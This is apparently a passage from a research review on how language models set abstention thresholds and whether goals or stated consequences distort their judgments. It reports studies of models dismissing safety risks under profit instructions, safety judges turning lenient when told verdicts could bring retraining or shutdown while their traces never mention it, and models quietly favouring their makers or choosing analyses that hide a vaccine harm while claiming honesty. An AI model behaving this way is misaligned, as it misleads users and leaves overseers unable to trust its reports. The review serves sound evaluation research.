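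The larger problem is how the analysis measures confidence. $M_1$ is the change in the probability of the best real answer minus the change in the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when that was the abstention option, and $M_1$ is therefore very close to the decision itself. If steering had only made Gemma more willing to risk an error, probability would still have moved from abstaining to the real answers, and the analysis would have counted much of that as a change in confidence. The steering results are good evidence that an internal state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that this state is an estimate of whether the answer is correct rather than a threshold for answering. A better test would be to steer the model in the same way and ask only how likely an answer is to be correct, with no option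 to abstain.

### Following a requested threshold

In Phase 4 the researchers told the models to estimate the probability that their answer was right, without writing it down, and to abstain if it was below a stated threshold. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from Phase 1 mattered about as much as the threshold did. For GPT-4o, the requested threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

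$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

where $C$ is its Phase 1 confidence in percentage points. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50} = C$. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it already abstained half the time at a requested threshold of 46%. The equation also implies that below about 54% confidence it would abstain more often than not even at a threshold of 0, when it should have answered everything. GPT-4o was therefore adjusting in the right direction but was far too cautious. The slope was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

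Kumaran and colleagues argue that the requested threshold changed the models' policy but not their confidence, because confidence measured in Phase 1 still predicted abstention at every threshold. But the models completed Phase 1 before they were given a threshold, so this measure could not show whether the instruction changed their confidence. RiskEval provides better evidence on this point because it measured confidence again under each penalty.

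The two measures of confidence were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4), and each improved predictions of abstention even when the other was known. Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted both measures. A model's decision to abstain therefore seems to depend on more than the confidence it states. RiskEval judged each decision by stated confidence alone, so it may have missed some of what the decision depended on.

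### Why the results differ

Both of the older experiments tested GPT-4o, with very different results. When Wu and colleagues told it about the 8-point penalty, its GPQA score rose only from −3.34 to −3.21, so its behavior probably changed little. When Kumaran and colleagues gave it a threshold, it abstained readily. RiskEval and the four-phase experiment also both included models from the DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next families, so differences between models probably don't fully explain the conflicting results.

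Kumaran and colleagues told the models the threshold, whereas the other two teams stated penalties and left the models to derive the threshold from them. Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to judge their confidence before deciding, much as Wu and colleagues did with separate calls. GPT-4o had to reply with a single number in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment but wrote out its reasoning in Wu and colleagues' test. The two experiments also used different questions.

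The results also depend on which models and prompts are used. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2. With the original Phase 4 instruction, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings and used the one that led Gemma to abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. These choices are reasonable in a study of how abstention works once it occurs, but the results can't show how often a model would adjust to an ordinary instruction.

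In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) varied the wording on the same 500 factual questions. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters and are much smaller than GPT-4o. The table shows how often they abstained on average. Where there was a threshold, it was 75%.

| Instruction | Share of questions on which the models abstained |
|---|---|
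| Answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
| Abstain below 75%; abstaining scores as 75% correct | 20% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure; a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one earns 1 | 24% |
| Say "I don't know" if you don't know (no threshold) | 55% |
| Abstain below 75%, and reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

Four of the five instructions stated the 75% threshold outright, yet the abstention rate under those four ranged from 10% to 91%. The way the instruction presented abstention mattered most. The comparison can't show how much harder it would have been for the models to derive the threshold from penalties, because no instruction required them to.

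Models that abstained often did not necessarily follow the threshold either. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstention should have risen, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line that named "I abstain" and by 5.5 points without it. On 40% of the items, one version of OLMo 3 made reversals such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one. A model with a fixed estimate of its chance of being correct could not do this while following the rule.

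Moon then supplied the probability as well as the threshold, so that the models only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer. Wu and colleagues had found the same pattern in larger models with their gamble. Models seem able to learn a rule and still fail to apply it when the prompt includes a real question.

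### Newer and larger models

Evidence from more capable models is more encouraging. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four of the most capable models available, with thresholds stated in the prompt. As Moon reports, all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Under the test's scoring rule, this means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the 75% threshold were right.

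The strongest model in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra, also came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. But it did not have to answer exam questions first, so the tasks may have been easier in the same way as Wu and colleagues' gamble.

The strongest models now in use probably do adjust their thresholds when the costs are explicit, so RiskEval's finding that models almost never abstain should not be generalized to them. They may not adjust them far enough, and the frontier models' low scores suggest that overconfidence would remain a problem even if they did. A model that applies a 75% threshold perfectly will still give too many wrong answers if it is 80% sure of claims that are true half the time.

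### Changing what tests reward

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each test to address the incentives behind this behavior. There are three common ways to score answers for a target $t$.

| Scoring | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | $1$ | $-t/(1-t)$ | $0$ |
| Credit for abstaining | $1$ | $0$ | $t$ |
| Bounded penalty | $1-t$ | $-t$ | $0$ |

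Adding $t$ to every entry in the last row gives the middle row, and dividing the last row by $1-t$ gives the first. Under all three, it is therefore best to answer exactly when the probability of being right is at least $t$. The 2025 version of the proposal used the first row, and the 2026 version used the second.

Moon's results show that stating such a rule isn't enough to make a small model follow it. They do not refute the proposal, whose main purpose is to change which models score well on tests. If tests stated a penalty, developers would have a reason to train models that respond to it.

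### Training a model to report its confidence

One way to train for this is to reward accurate confidence and apply the threshold outside the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues developed such a method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$y-(c-y)^2 = 2cy-c^2.$$

A model that reports 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and loses 0.81 if it is wrong. If it reports confidence $c$ and its true chance of being right is $q$, its average reward is $2cq-c^2$. This is highest when $c=q$, so the model does best by reporting its confidence accurately.

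The reward has a useful connection to thresholds, which He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove. Suppose someone shows the answer only when $c\ge t$ and scores it by the bounded rule, so that it earns $y-t$. Averaging over all targets from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt = cy-\frac{c^2}{2},$$

which is half the reward. Training the model to report its confidence accurately therefore also trains it to be useful at every threshold, without anyone having to choose one in advance.

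Raising an external threshold can never lead to more answers, but the threshold does not make the model's confidence accurate. Moon applied such a threshold to the small models' own judgments of whether their answers were correct, after adjusting those judgments to match accuracy. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon made the adjustment on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the result at 75% was worse than always abstaining.

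### Training at a requested threshold

The alternative is to put the target in the prompt and train the model to make the decision itself. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-14B and the bounded rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). At a threshold of 0.85, for example, a right answer earned 0.15, a wrong one lost 0.85 and abstaining earned 0. They trained the model at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it at two new ones, 0.65 and 0.85.

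Before training, the model answered 79% of the trivia questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. After training with all three thresholds, it answered 28%, and 22% of its answers were wrong. But raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share it answered by only about 2 percentage points. The share fell just as much in a comparison model whose reward always used 0.75, whatever threshold the prompt gave. Training had made the model generally more cautious without teaching it to adjust to the threshold. The trained models' average scores also varied a lot between repeated runs, so the comparison between the two rewards was inconclusive.

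Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate selector, a copy of the model that they trained only to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. The selector accepted more trivia answers than the original model's calibrated judgment did (31% of questions instead of 20%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23%). It also did better than the original model's judgment on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, but scored slightly below always abstaining.

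Jiayun Wu and colleagues had found a similar insensitivity in 2025, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one model with many different targets, and its rate of wrong answers hardly depended on the target. According to He and colleagues, this results from a detail of the training method. For each question, the method samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It then divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

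Suppose four of eight responses abstain and four are wrong. At a target of 0.5, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, so the abstentions are 0.5 above average and the wrong answers 0.5 below. At a target of 0.9, a wrong answer scores −9, and the differences are 4.5. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so the larger penalty at the higher target is lost. He and colleagues found that most groups of responses contained only one or two distinct scores, so the difference in penalties was lost most of the time.

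Leaving out the division restores the difference, but a wrong answer at a target of 0.99 then loses 99 points, and a few such cases can overwhelm everything else the model is learning. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three scores by $(1-t)^b$ and raise $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 during training. This moves the scores from the first row of the scoring table to the last without changing the right decision.

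The 4-billion-parameter model trained by He and colleagues abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. In a comparison run that kept $b$ at 1 from the start, the model again failed to distinguish the targets. This may explain Terven and colleagues' result, because their reward was also equivalent to setting $b$ to 1 and they had already left out the division. But they trained on 504 questions, compared with He and colleagues' 30,000, so the amount of training could be responsible instead.

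Training a model directly on when to answer can also make its decisions depend on the prompt's wording. Moon trained a small model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold it had not been trained on. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. A version trained at four thresholds behaved more consistently as the threshold changed, but the same request still made it answer nearly every question.

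A trained model may also do better for reasons unrelated to its threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a model trained to abstain with a model that was not trained to abstain but has a filter that removes its least certain answers. Both answer 73% of trivia questions. With a good enough filter, the second model was as good as the first at choosing which questions to skip. The trained model still made fewer errors because it had become better at answering.

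Hard factual questions remain a weak point for all these methods. The larger model from He and colleagues, with 30 billion parameters, almost always met the requested accuracy in mathematics. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of such questions, it could correctly answer only about 8%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted averaged 37 percentage points below the target. It scored −0.13 there, so a user would have lost less by ignoring it. The model trained to report its confidence scored −0.31 on the same questions.

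A model trained to follow a target also gives its user less information than one that states a probability. In the factory, its answer could show the board whether the evidence met a threshold of 10%, but the maintenance manager would have to ask again with a threshold of 8%. He et al. show that asking a model the same set of questions at many targets gives a rough picture of the confidence behind its decisions. For example, if it abstains on 30% of questions at a target of 0.5 and 36% at 0.6, it behaves as though its confidence were between those values on about 6% of them. This estimate describes the whole set, and the model might still treat a particular question inconsistently across targets.

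## Experiments on whether goals and consequences distort models' reading of evidence

A penalty for wrong answers indicates how bad an error would be. An instruction to maximize profits may do that too, but it may also make one answer more desirable than the other. To test the effects of such instructions, researchers keep the evidence the same, change the goal or the consequences, and check whether the model's judgment changes. They have found such changes fairly easily. It is harder to show whether the model changed how much evidence it required or how it interpreted the evidence, and whether an experiment can distinguish the two depends largely on what the model was asked to report.

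### A profit instruction

The factory log came from an experiment by So, who gave eight language models the role of financial assistant at a fictional company that makes cleaning products. In each run, a model read one of three documents. The first was that log, which showed rising incidents. The second showed near misses concentrated on one shift, which a manager attributed to that shift's good reporting habits. The third concerned a bathroom cleaner whose average eye-irritation score was on the boundary of a stricter hazard category, though the company's expert preferred the lower median. The reassuring interpretation could have been right in all three cases.

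In a third of the runs, the model had no stated objective. In another third, its instructions said that profitability was the primary objective and that it should neither escalate routine problems nor miss serious ones. In the rest, the instructions also listed the costs of both mistakes. There were 50 runs of each combination, for a total of 3,600.

Three language models then classified the responses. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the eight models tested. Under the plain profit instruction, the share of judgments that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points. The share of runs in which the models recommended alerting the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%, or about 167 fewer recommendations in 1,200 runs. That share was 66.0% when the instructions listed both costs. With a profit instruction, the models also rated the problems as less severe. They sometimes chose "low",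 which they did only 0.3% of the time without one.

### What the severity ratings show

According to So, a change of threshold alone cannot explain the severity ratings. In the factory example, fitting shut-offs raised the threshold without changing the estimate. If the profit instruction had only made the models more reluctant to alert the board, they should have described the documents the same way as before. Instead they described the same problems as less serious, which looks like motivated distortion.

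This inference is weaker than it looks, because the models chose between "high", "medium" and "low" instead of giving the probability of a hazard. Each of these words has its own threshold, like the climate panel's "likely" and "very likely". A model could interpret the log exactly as before and still require more evidence to answer "high".

Severity is also a judgment of how bad a problem is, so in the threshold formula it belongs with the harm from a miss, not with the probability. The instructions didn't explain whether "severity" meant harm to workers or harm to the business, and an assistant whose objective is profit could reasonably assume the latter. Because of this ambiguity, So treats board alerts as the main result, since deciding whether the board should know doesn't require a definition of severity. This makes the main result clearer, but it doesn't strengthen the case for distortion,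 because a higher threshold would also lead to fewer alerts.

The reasoning traces are better evidence. Over 99% of them acknowledged the risk, with or without the profit instruction, so the models had not overlooked it. Without the instruction, 56% of traces used money as a reason to alert the board, for example because an investigation costs less than a lawsuit, and 24% used it as a reason to dismiss the risk. With the instruction, these figures were 46% and 36%. If the instruction had only made the models give more weight to money, both kinds of argument should have become more common. Instead, the first became less common and the second more common, as one would expect if the models were searching for reasons not to send an alert. However, the arguments in a trace may not have determined the answer.

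In a second experiment, with 3,240 runs on four models, So compared eight objectives and removed the sentence about avoiding both mistakes. A profit objective raised dismissive judgments by 8.3 points, and efficiency and growth objectives each raised them by 9.7 points. An objective that mentioned only safety changed them by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. From this, So concludes that the models were not merely following instructions, because if they were, the safety objective should have made them more cautious.

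But the safety objective may have had little room to increase flagging. According to So, the profit instruction had a small effect on the bathroom cleaner because the models already dismissed that risk nearly as often as they could. Similarly, a model that already flags the other documents nearly every time can't flag them much more often. We can't easily tell how much room there was, because So reports only changes from the baseline for this experiment.

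The results for the other objectives suggest another explanation. The "reasonable diligence" objective doesn't obviously favor profit over safety, but it raised dismissive judgments by 6.1 points, just short of statistical significance. If stating almost any objective makes these models more dismissive, the safety objective may have made them cautious enough to cancel that effect.

Whichever explanation is right, this is a problem for the company, whose written policies told the model in every run to alert the board to safety trends that suggested systemic risk. A director who compared severity ratings from two such systems could conclude that one factory was safer, when the systems differed only in a sentence about profit.

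### Large differences between models

Individual models differed widely from the average. With the plain profit instruction, dismissive judgments rose by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, by more than 15 for Grok 3 Mini and by about 12 for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model hardly changed under either version of the instructions. The remaining two models, from ByteDance and Baidu, responded mainly when the instructions listed both costs. This is odd because that version gave them more reason to take a missed hazard seriously.

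With only eight models, the average depends a good deal on which ones So chose. The overall effect is clearly significant in most of the analyses, but it narrowly misses significance in the one that allows most for differences between models and documents (p = 0.06). In another 1,800 runs across five other industries, the effect was in the same direction in all of them, ranging from 5.8 points in healthcare to 20 in merger advice. All eight models are well behind the best now available.

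A preliminary experiment suggests that more reasoning reduces the effect of the profit instruction. When So raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low or default to high, the effect fell from about 20 points to 3. However, the experiment had only 10 runs of each combination, and the models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every level of effort.

### Judges that know what their verdicts will cause

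Developers often use one language model to judge whether another model's responses are safe. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether such a judge's verdicts change when its instructions describe their consequences. They collected 1,520 responses, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, and had three models label each one safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 verdicts. In one condition, the instructions mentioned no consequences. In the other three, they said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that such models would be permanently shut down, or that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

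The judges became more lenient, mostly towards subtly harmful responses, such as one that explained which household chemicals react together but left out the safety warnings. The table shows how often they labeled these responses unsafe. HarmBench and WildGuard are collections of prompts written to get harmful answers from a model.

| Prompts | Judge | No consequences | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide deployment |
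|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 39% | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| HarmBench | DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 26% | 31% | 23% |
| HarmBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| WildGuard | Qwen2.5-72B | 41% | 41% | 43% | 43% |
| WildGuard | DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 35% | 33% | 28% | 37% |
| WildGuard | DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 41% | 40% | 39% |

The leniency is consistent for HarmBench but not for WildGuard. Gupta and colleagues give headline average drops of 2.6 to 3.0 points for the three conditions, but the drops in their detailed results for these two collections average only 2.2 points for retraining, 1.3 for shutdown and 1.2 for deployment. Of the 72 comparisons, 46 show a drop, 10 show no change and 16 show a rise.

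An unsafe verdict is a kind of alarm, so the threshold formula applies. If condemning a harmless response is as bad as passing a harmful one, the judge should call a response unsafe when it is at least 50% likely to be harmful. If the threat of shutdown makes condemning a harmless response three times as bad as passing a harmful one, the threshold rises to 3/(3+1), or 75%, and a response that is 60% likely to be harmful passes. Leniency in the shutdown condition could therefore be a reasonable threshold shift, with no change in how the judge reads the response.

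The same reasoning implies that the judge should be stricter in the deployment condition. Passing a harmful response is worse if it helps put a dangerous model in front of millions of people, and making that error three times as bad lowers the threshold to 25%. Gupta and colleagues predicted stricter judgments, and were surprised when DeepSeek-R1's largest drop on the HarmBench responses, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came in this condition. Deployment can also make it worse to wrongly fail a good model, since millions of people would have to do without it. But this would justify leniency only if that loss grew more than the harm from a dangerous model, which is a strange assumption to make when judging safety.

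The leniency in the retraining condition is also hard to explain by the harm a wrong judgment would do. The instructions said that retraining would improve a model's alignment and capabilities, so retraining a good model would do little harm, and much less than shutting it down. Yet the judges were at least as lenient when the consequence was retraining as when it was shutdown.

Two other explanations fit the overall pattern better. One is that the judges may have favored whatever was good for the model they were judging. A model benefits from avoiding retraining, avoiding shutdown and being widely deployed, so this preference would produce leniency in all three conditions. It would also fail the working test, because the benefit doesn't depend on whether the verdict is wrong.

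Alternatively, the judges may have responded to the mere presence of an official-sounding notice in their instructions. Gupta and colleagues didn't test a notice of similar length that mentioned no consequences, so their results can't separate these explanations. The notices also referred to "this evaluation" without making clear whose scores mattered, so a judge might have interpreted them as referring to an evaluation of itself.

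### Traces that never mention the consequences

DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge that wrote out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched its traces from the three conditions with consequences (4,560 by their count) for terms such as "retrain", "shut down", "millions of users" and "consequence", and found none. They conclude that people who monitor reasoning traces would miss this bias.

The search shows that the judge didn't openly argue for passing a response to save a model from shutdown. But a keyword search misses reasoning phrased in other words, such as a remark that a harsh verdict would be unfair to the developers. It also can't show that the notice affected any particular verdict. Most verdicts didn't change, and in those cases there may have been no influence to mention.

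A count of exactly zero is a little surprising. The list included ordinary words like "production", "permanently" and "consequence", and many of the responses were about dangerous chemicals and other hazards, so thousands of traces should contain at least a few accidental matches. It would be worth checking that the search worked before relying on the result.

Some models discuss an influence openly and others deny it, rather than leaving it unmentioned. Training can also make reasoning traces misleading. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that models trained towards a goal can learn to write plausible justifications for pursuing it against their instructions.

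### Estimates that depend on a donation

The studies by So and by Gupta and colleagues measured decisions or coarse ratings, which a threshold shift can change. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, mostly avoided this problem by asking for numbers. In one of their tasks, a user wants the most accurate possible estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the total number of spots on the world's giraffes. The user also mentions a bet with a friend that will send a donation to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain figure and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version swaps the two causes.

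The figure was the model's own median answer when nobody mentioned a bet, much as Thaler used people's medians. A model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. If $f$ is the share of answers on the good side across both versions, the measure of bias is

$$\text{bias} = 2\,(f - 0.5),$$

which is 0 for a model that ignores the bet and 1 for a model that always helps the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so about 90% of their answers were on the good side. GPT-5.6 had the lowest score among the leading models, at 0.16, or 58% of answers.

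The consequences of errors can't explain this, because the donation depends on which number the model gives, not on whether the number is right. In this way it is like the embarrassment any alert would cause the factory's owner. The task also involved no yes-or-no decision that a threshold could affect.

In one trace, a good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6's answer was below 40 million. The model's estimate went from 54 million to 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and then 36 million, where it stopped. It repeatedly described its current figure as honest and said it would ignore the bet. Each adjustment, such as assuming fewer spots per giraffe, was plausible in itself. The fault was that the model stopped adjusting only once its estimate was below 40 million, like the system that rereads a factory log only when the first result is unfavorable.

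Qwen3.6 often wrote openly in its trace that it should choose a number on the good side, so a user who read the trace would know not to trust the estimate. Claude's traces more often denied any influence. Betley and colleagues had a language model classify these statements, which catches paraphrases that a list of keywords would miss. They can't tell whether a model that denies the influence is hiding it or is unable to detect it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which uses the same bet, reports that models are more likely to predict bias in a future answer than to acknowledge it in an answer they have already given.

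More reasoning doesn't clearly solve the problem. For most of the models, longer reasoning traces were associated with less bias, but the models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate was unwelcome, so the long traces included more such cases. The three Claude Opus models tested at both high and maximum effort were less biased at maximum. This is better evidence that reasoning helps, and it agrees with So's small experiment on o4-mini.

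### Whose preference it is

Whether the models were acting on their own values is less clear. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Value Leakage*, a commenter argued that the user had shown which answer they wanted, and that the models might simply have given it. The commenter added that the range of plausible answers is so wide that a model could choose a convenient one without stating anything it considered false.

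Some of the variations support the first point. The bias was among the largest when the only consequence was that the user and their friend would have to run 200 meters naked, which doesn't seem to involve a moral principle. Claude models still leaned towards the user, though less strongly, when the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose a charity. Treutlein replied that the user had also asked for the most accurate estimate, and that in another task the models gave some answers they would very rarely have given otherwise. Whose preference biased the estimate makes little difference to someone who relies on it. It matters more to a developer trying to fix the bias, because training a model to stop pleasing users may not affect its other preferences.

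The wide range of plausible answers also means that a model could have changed its reported estimate without changing its belief, though the user gets a distorted estimate either way. For example, a model that considers any number from 20 to 60 million plausible could answer 36 million to help a charity while still thinking that 45 million is more likely.

### Judging their own makers

In other tasks, the user gave no hint of wanting a particular answer. Betley and colleagues had users say they were considering investing in a particular AI company and ask for the probability that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI's models showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less favorable when the user mentioned Google.

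The commenter reanalyzed the data for Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold across the three wordings of the question. The gap is not statistically significant when generalizing to other wordings. Gemini also gave its lowest probabilities when the user mentioned Anthropic, though it has no obvious reason to favor that company. Perhaps an investment in Anthropic just makes models think of a company that would do well. Treutlein agreed that three wordings were too few to measure variation between wordings, but pointed out that other tasks had found the same preference.

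In the most convincing of these experiments, the user asks for relevant studies instead of a forecast. The user has an interesting job and an offer of a better-paid but duller one. According to one well-known paper, employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason not to worry about the dullness. Claude Fable 5 cited the paper in 50% of responses when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper in terms more favorable to accepting the offer when it came from Anthropic. Each response might look reasonable on its own, as a drug company's published trials can when the company withholds the unfavorable ones.

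Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for the same tendency on a larger scale, and published their plan before collecting data. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favorably each response treated the company. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more favorably than other companies'. The study found no good evidence of this for Google, Meta or Alibaba. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete favoritism.

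The two studies' results for OpenAI conflict, probably because they measured different things. A model might defend its maker when discussing a scandal without changing its forecast for the whole industry. Finke and Casper scored the tone of a response, and a gentler tone could reflect a higher standard of proof for accusations against the maker, a different view of the facts, or a choice of what to mention. They also leave open whether the companies intended the gentler tone.

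The evidence on models judging their own work is mixed. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents sets of four answers to grade, all written by the same model but labeled as coming from different models. On mathematical proofs, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 chose the answer labeled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labeled GPT-4o 26% of the time. An agent running GPT-5.4 showed no such preference on the proofs, though it favored the GPT-4o label on ordinary questions. Telling the agents to open only the columns with questions and answers removed the bias in both, but telling them to use whatever columns were appropriate for a fair assessment removed it only in the Claude agent.

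Anthropic has tested whether its models rate a transcript higher when they believe that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the effect was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but larger for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tests AI monitors for a similar bias by checking whether they rate an action's risk differently when told that they took the action themselves.

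Models also predict their own behavior too favorably. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about a generic AI agent. On tests where a high rate means harmful behavior, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for the generic agent. They predicted higher scores for themselves on a test of ability, so they weren't just choosing lower numbers for themselves in general. Their answers about a generic agent predicted their actual behavior at least as well as their answers about themselves, so in this case an evaluator loses nothing by asking about a generic agent instead.

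### The same data under different labels

A model can also prefer a conclusion because of what it already believes, without any instruction or consequence. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tried to separate the reasonable influence of prior beliefs from a biased search for evidence, a distinction that Tappin and colleagues found hard to draw in experiments on people. Four AI agents analyzed invented data in 1,800 runs, writing their own code and choosing their own methods. Each comparison used the same numbers and changed only the labels.

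In the medical task, each agent used 20,000 patient records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labeled alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others. In separate tests, all four agents had considered alcohol a much more likely cause than vaccination. Although the data were identical under both labels, three of the agents usually concluded that alcohol caused the cancer and that vaccination didn't.

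Prior beliefs can justify some of this, since weak evidence for a surprising claim should leave doubt. The harm an error would cause could also justify some of it, though Yang doesn't discuss this. Wrongly announcing that a vaccine causes cancer could lead many people to refuse it, so an agent might reasonably require stronger evidence for that conclusion. But neither reason justifies choosing a statistical method based on the result it gives.

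Yang tested for this by having every agent choose whether to adjust for doctor visits and medication recorded after the exposure. A proper analysis leaves these out, because the exposure may have caused them. In one version of the data, the exposure caused cancer, and the adjustment hid much of the effect. In the other, the exposure was harmless, and the adjustment made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent based its final answer on the improper adjustment.

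| Agent | Harmful exposure, "alcohol" | Harmful exposure, "vaccine" | Harmless exposure, "alcohol" | Harmless exposure, "vaccine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 adjusted for later visits in 66% of the vaccine runs when this hid a harm, and in none when it would have created an apparent one. An honest but mistaken belief that vaccine studies should make this adjustment doesn't explain the difference, because an agent with that belief would adjust in both versions of the data. GLM-5.2 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 3.5 Flash favored the adjustment for vaccines when it hid a harm and for alcohol when it created an apparent one. Claude also kept working for longer after an unwelcome result. After running the proper analysis on the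 harmful exposure, it ran about four and a half more commands on average if the label was "vaccine", but only about one if it was "alcohol".

This is probably the best evidence that models read evidence selectively, because the pattern reverses with the result, which a threshold can't explain. Yang's tests on elections and military forecasts provide weaker evidence, because conclusions followed the agents' prior beliefs but there was no such reversal to examine. The fault is avoidable, since GPT-5.6 Sol tended to apply a fixed rule about which variables to include, whatever the result.

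Clearer instructions helped GLM-5.2 as well. In the version with a real harm, it blamed alcohol in every run but the vaccine in only 12%. The vaccine figure rose to 28% when Yang explained that the task was to find the total effect of the exposure, and to 46% when the instructions also pointed out that the visits and medication came after the exposure.

### Why a replication of human experiments found so little

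Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They gave ten models the materials from four published experiments in which people had formed opinions on subjects such as energy policy, fracking and tax cuts. Some versions encouraged accuracy, for example by warning participants that they would have to justify their opinions, while others encouraged party loyalty, for example by warning them that they would have to justify their choice of party. Across the versions, no model's average responses correlated strongly with the average human responses.

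This conflicts less with the other experiments than it seems to. A reminder of party loyalty affects people who have a party, but most of these models had no assigned identity, so the reminder gave them no conclusion to prefer. By contrast, So told the models what to pursue, and Betley and colleagues told them which answer would help the good cause. However, Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic profiles when replicating one study, and still did not get humanlike results.

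They also tested whether models respond as people do, which is different from testing whether a goal distorts a model's judgment, because a model could be badly biased in ways that people aren't. Tappin and colleagues' criticism applies to several of the original experiments, since people may treat their own party's endorsement as evidence that a policy is good. If the human results don't clearly show motivated reasoning, a model's failure to reproduce them isn't clear evidence that the model is free of it.

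The format of the answers probably mattered as well. Pate and colleagues' models mostly replied with a number on a short scale, while Yang's agents could run any number of analyses. An agent with more choices has more opportunities to make them selectively, and Yang found that GLM-5.2's bias shrank when the instructions left it less discretion.

Missing answers make the replication harder to interpret. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons of opinions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered too rarely to be included in any. Some models were more likely to answer depending on the version they were given. If a model declines mainly when a question is politically charged, the remaining answers may come from the cases where bias was least likely to appear.

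Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, give another reason not to assume that models pursue whatever they say they prefer. They offered models a reward for good work on a task. When the reward was an outcome the models had consistently chosen over others, their work was no better than when it was an unattractive outcome or when there was no reward, although urging the models to do well did make a difference. Betley and colleagues found the opposite in an exploratory test, where models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. The preferred outcome in that test was a direct result of the task, while Zhou and Ackerman offered it as a separate reward. Models may respond to the results of their work without responding to separate rewards.

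## How an evaluation could tell a moved threshold from a distorted judgment

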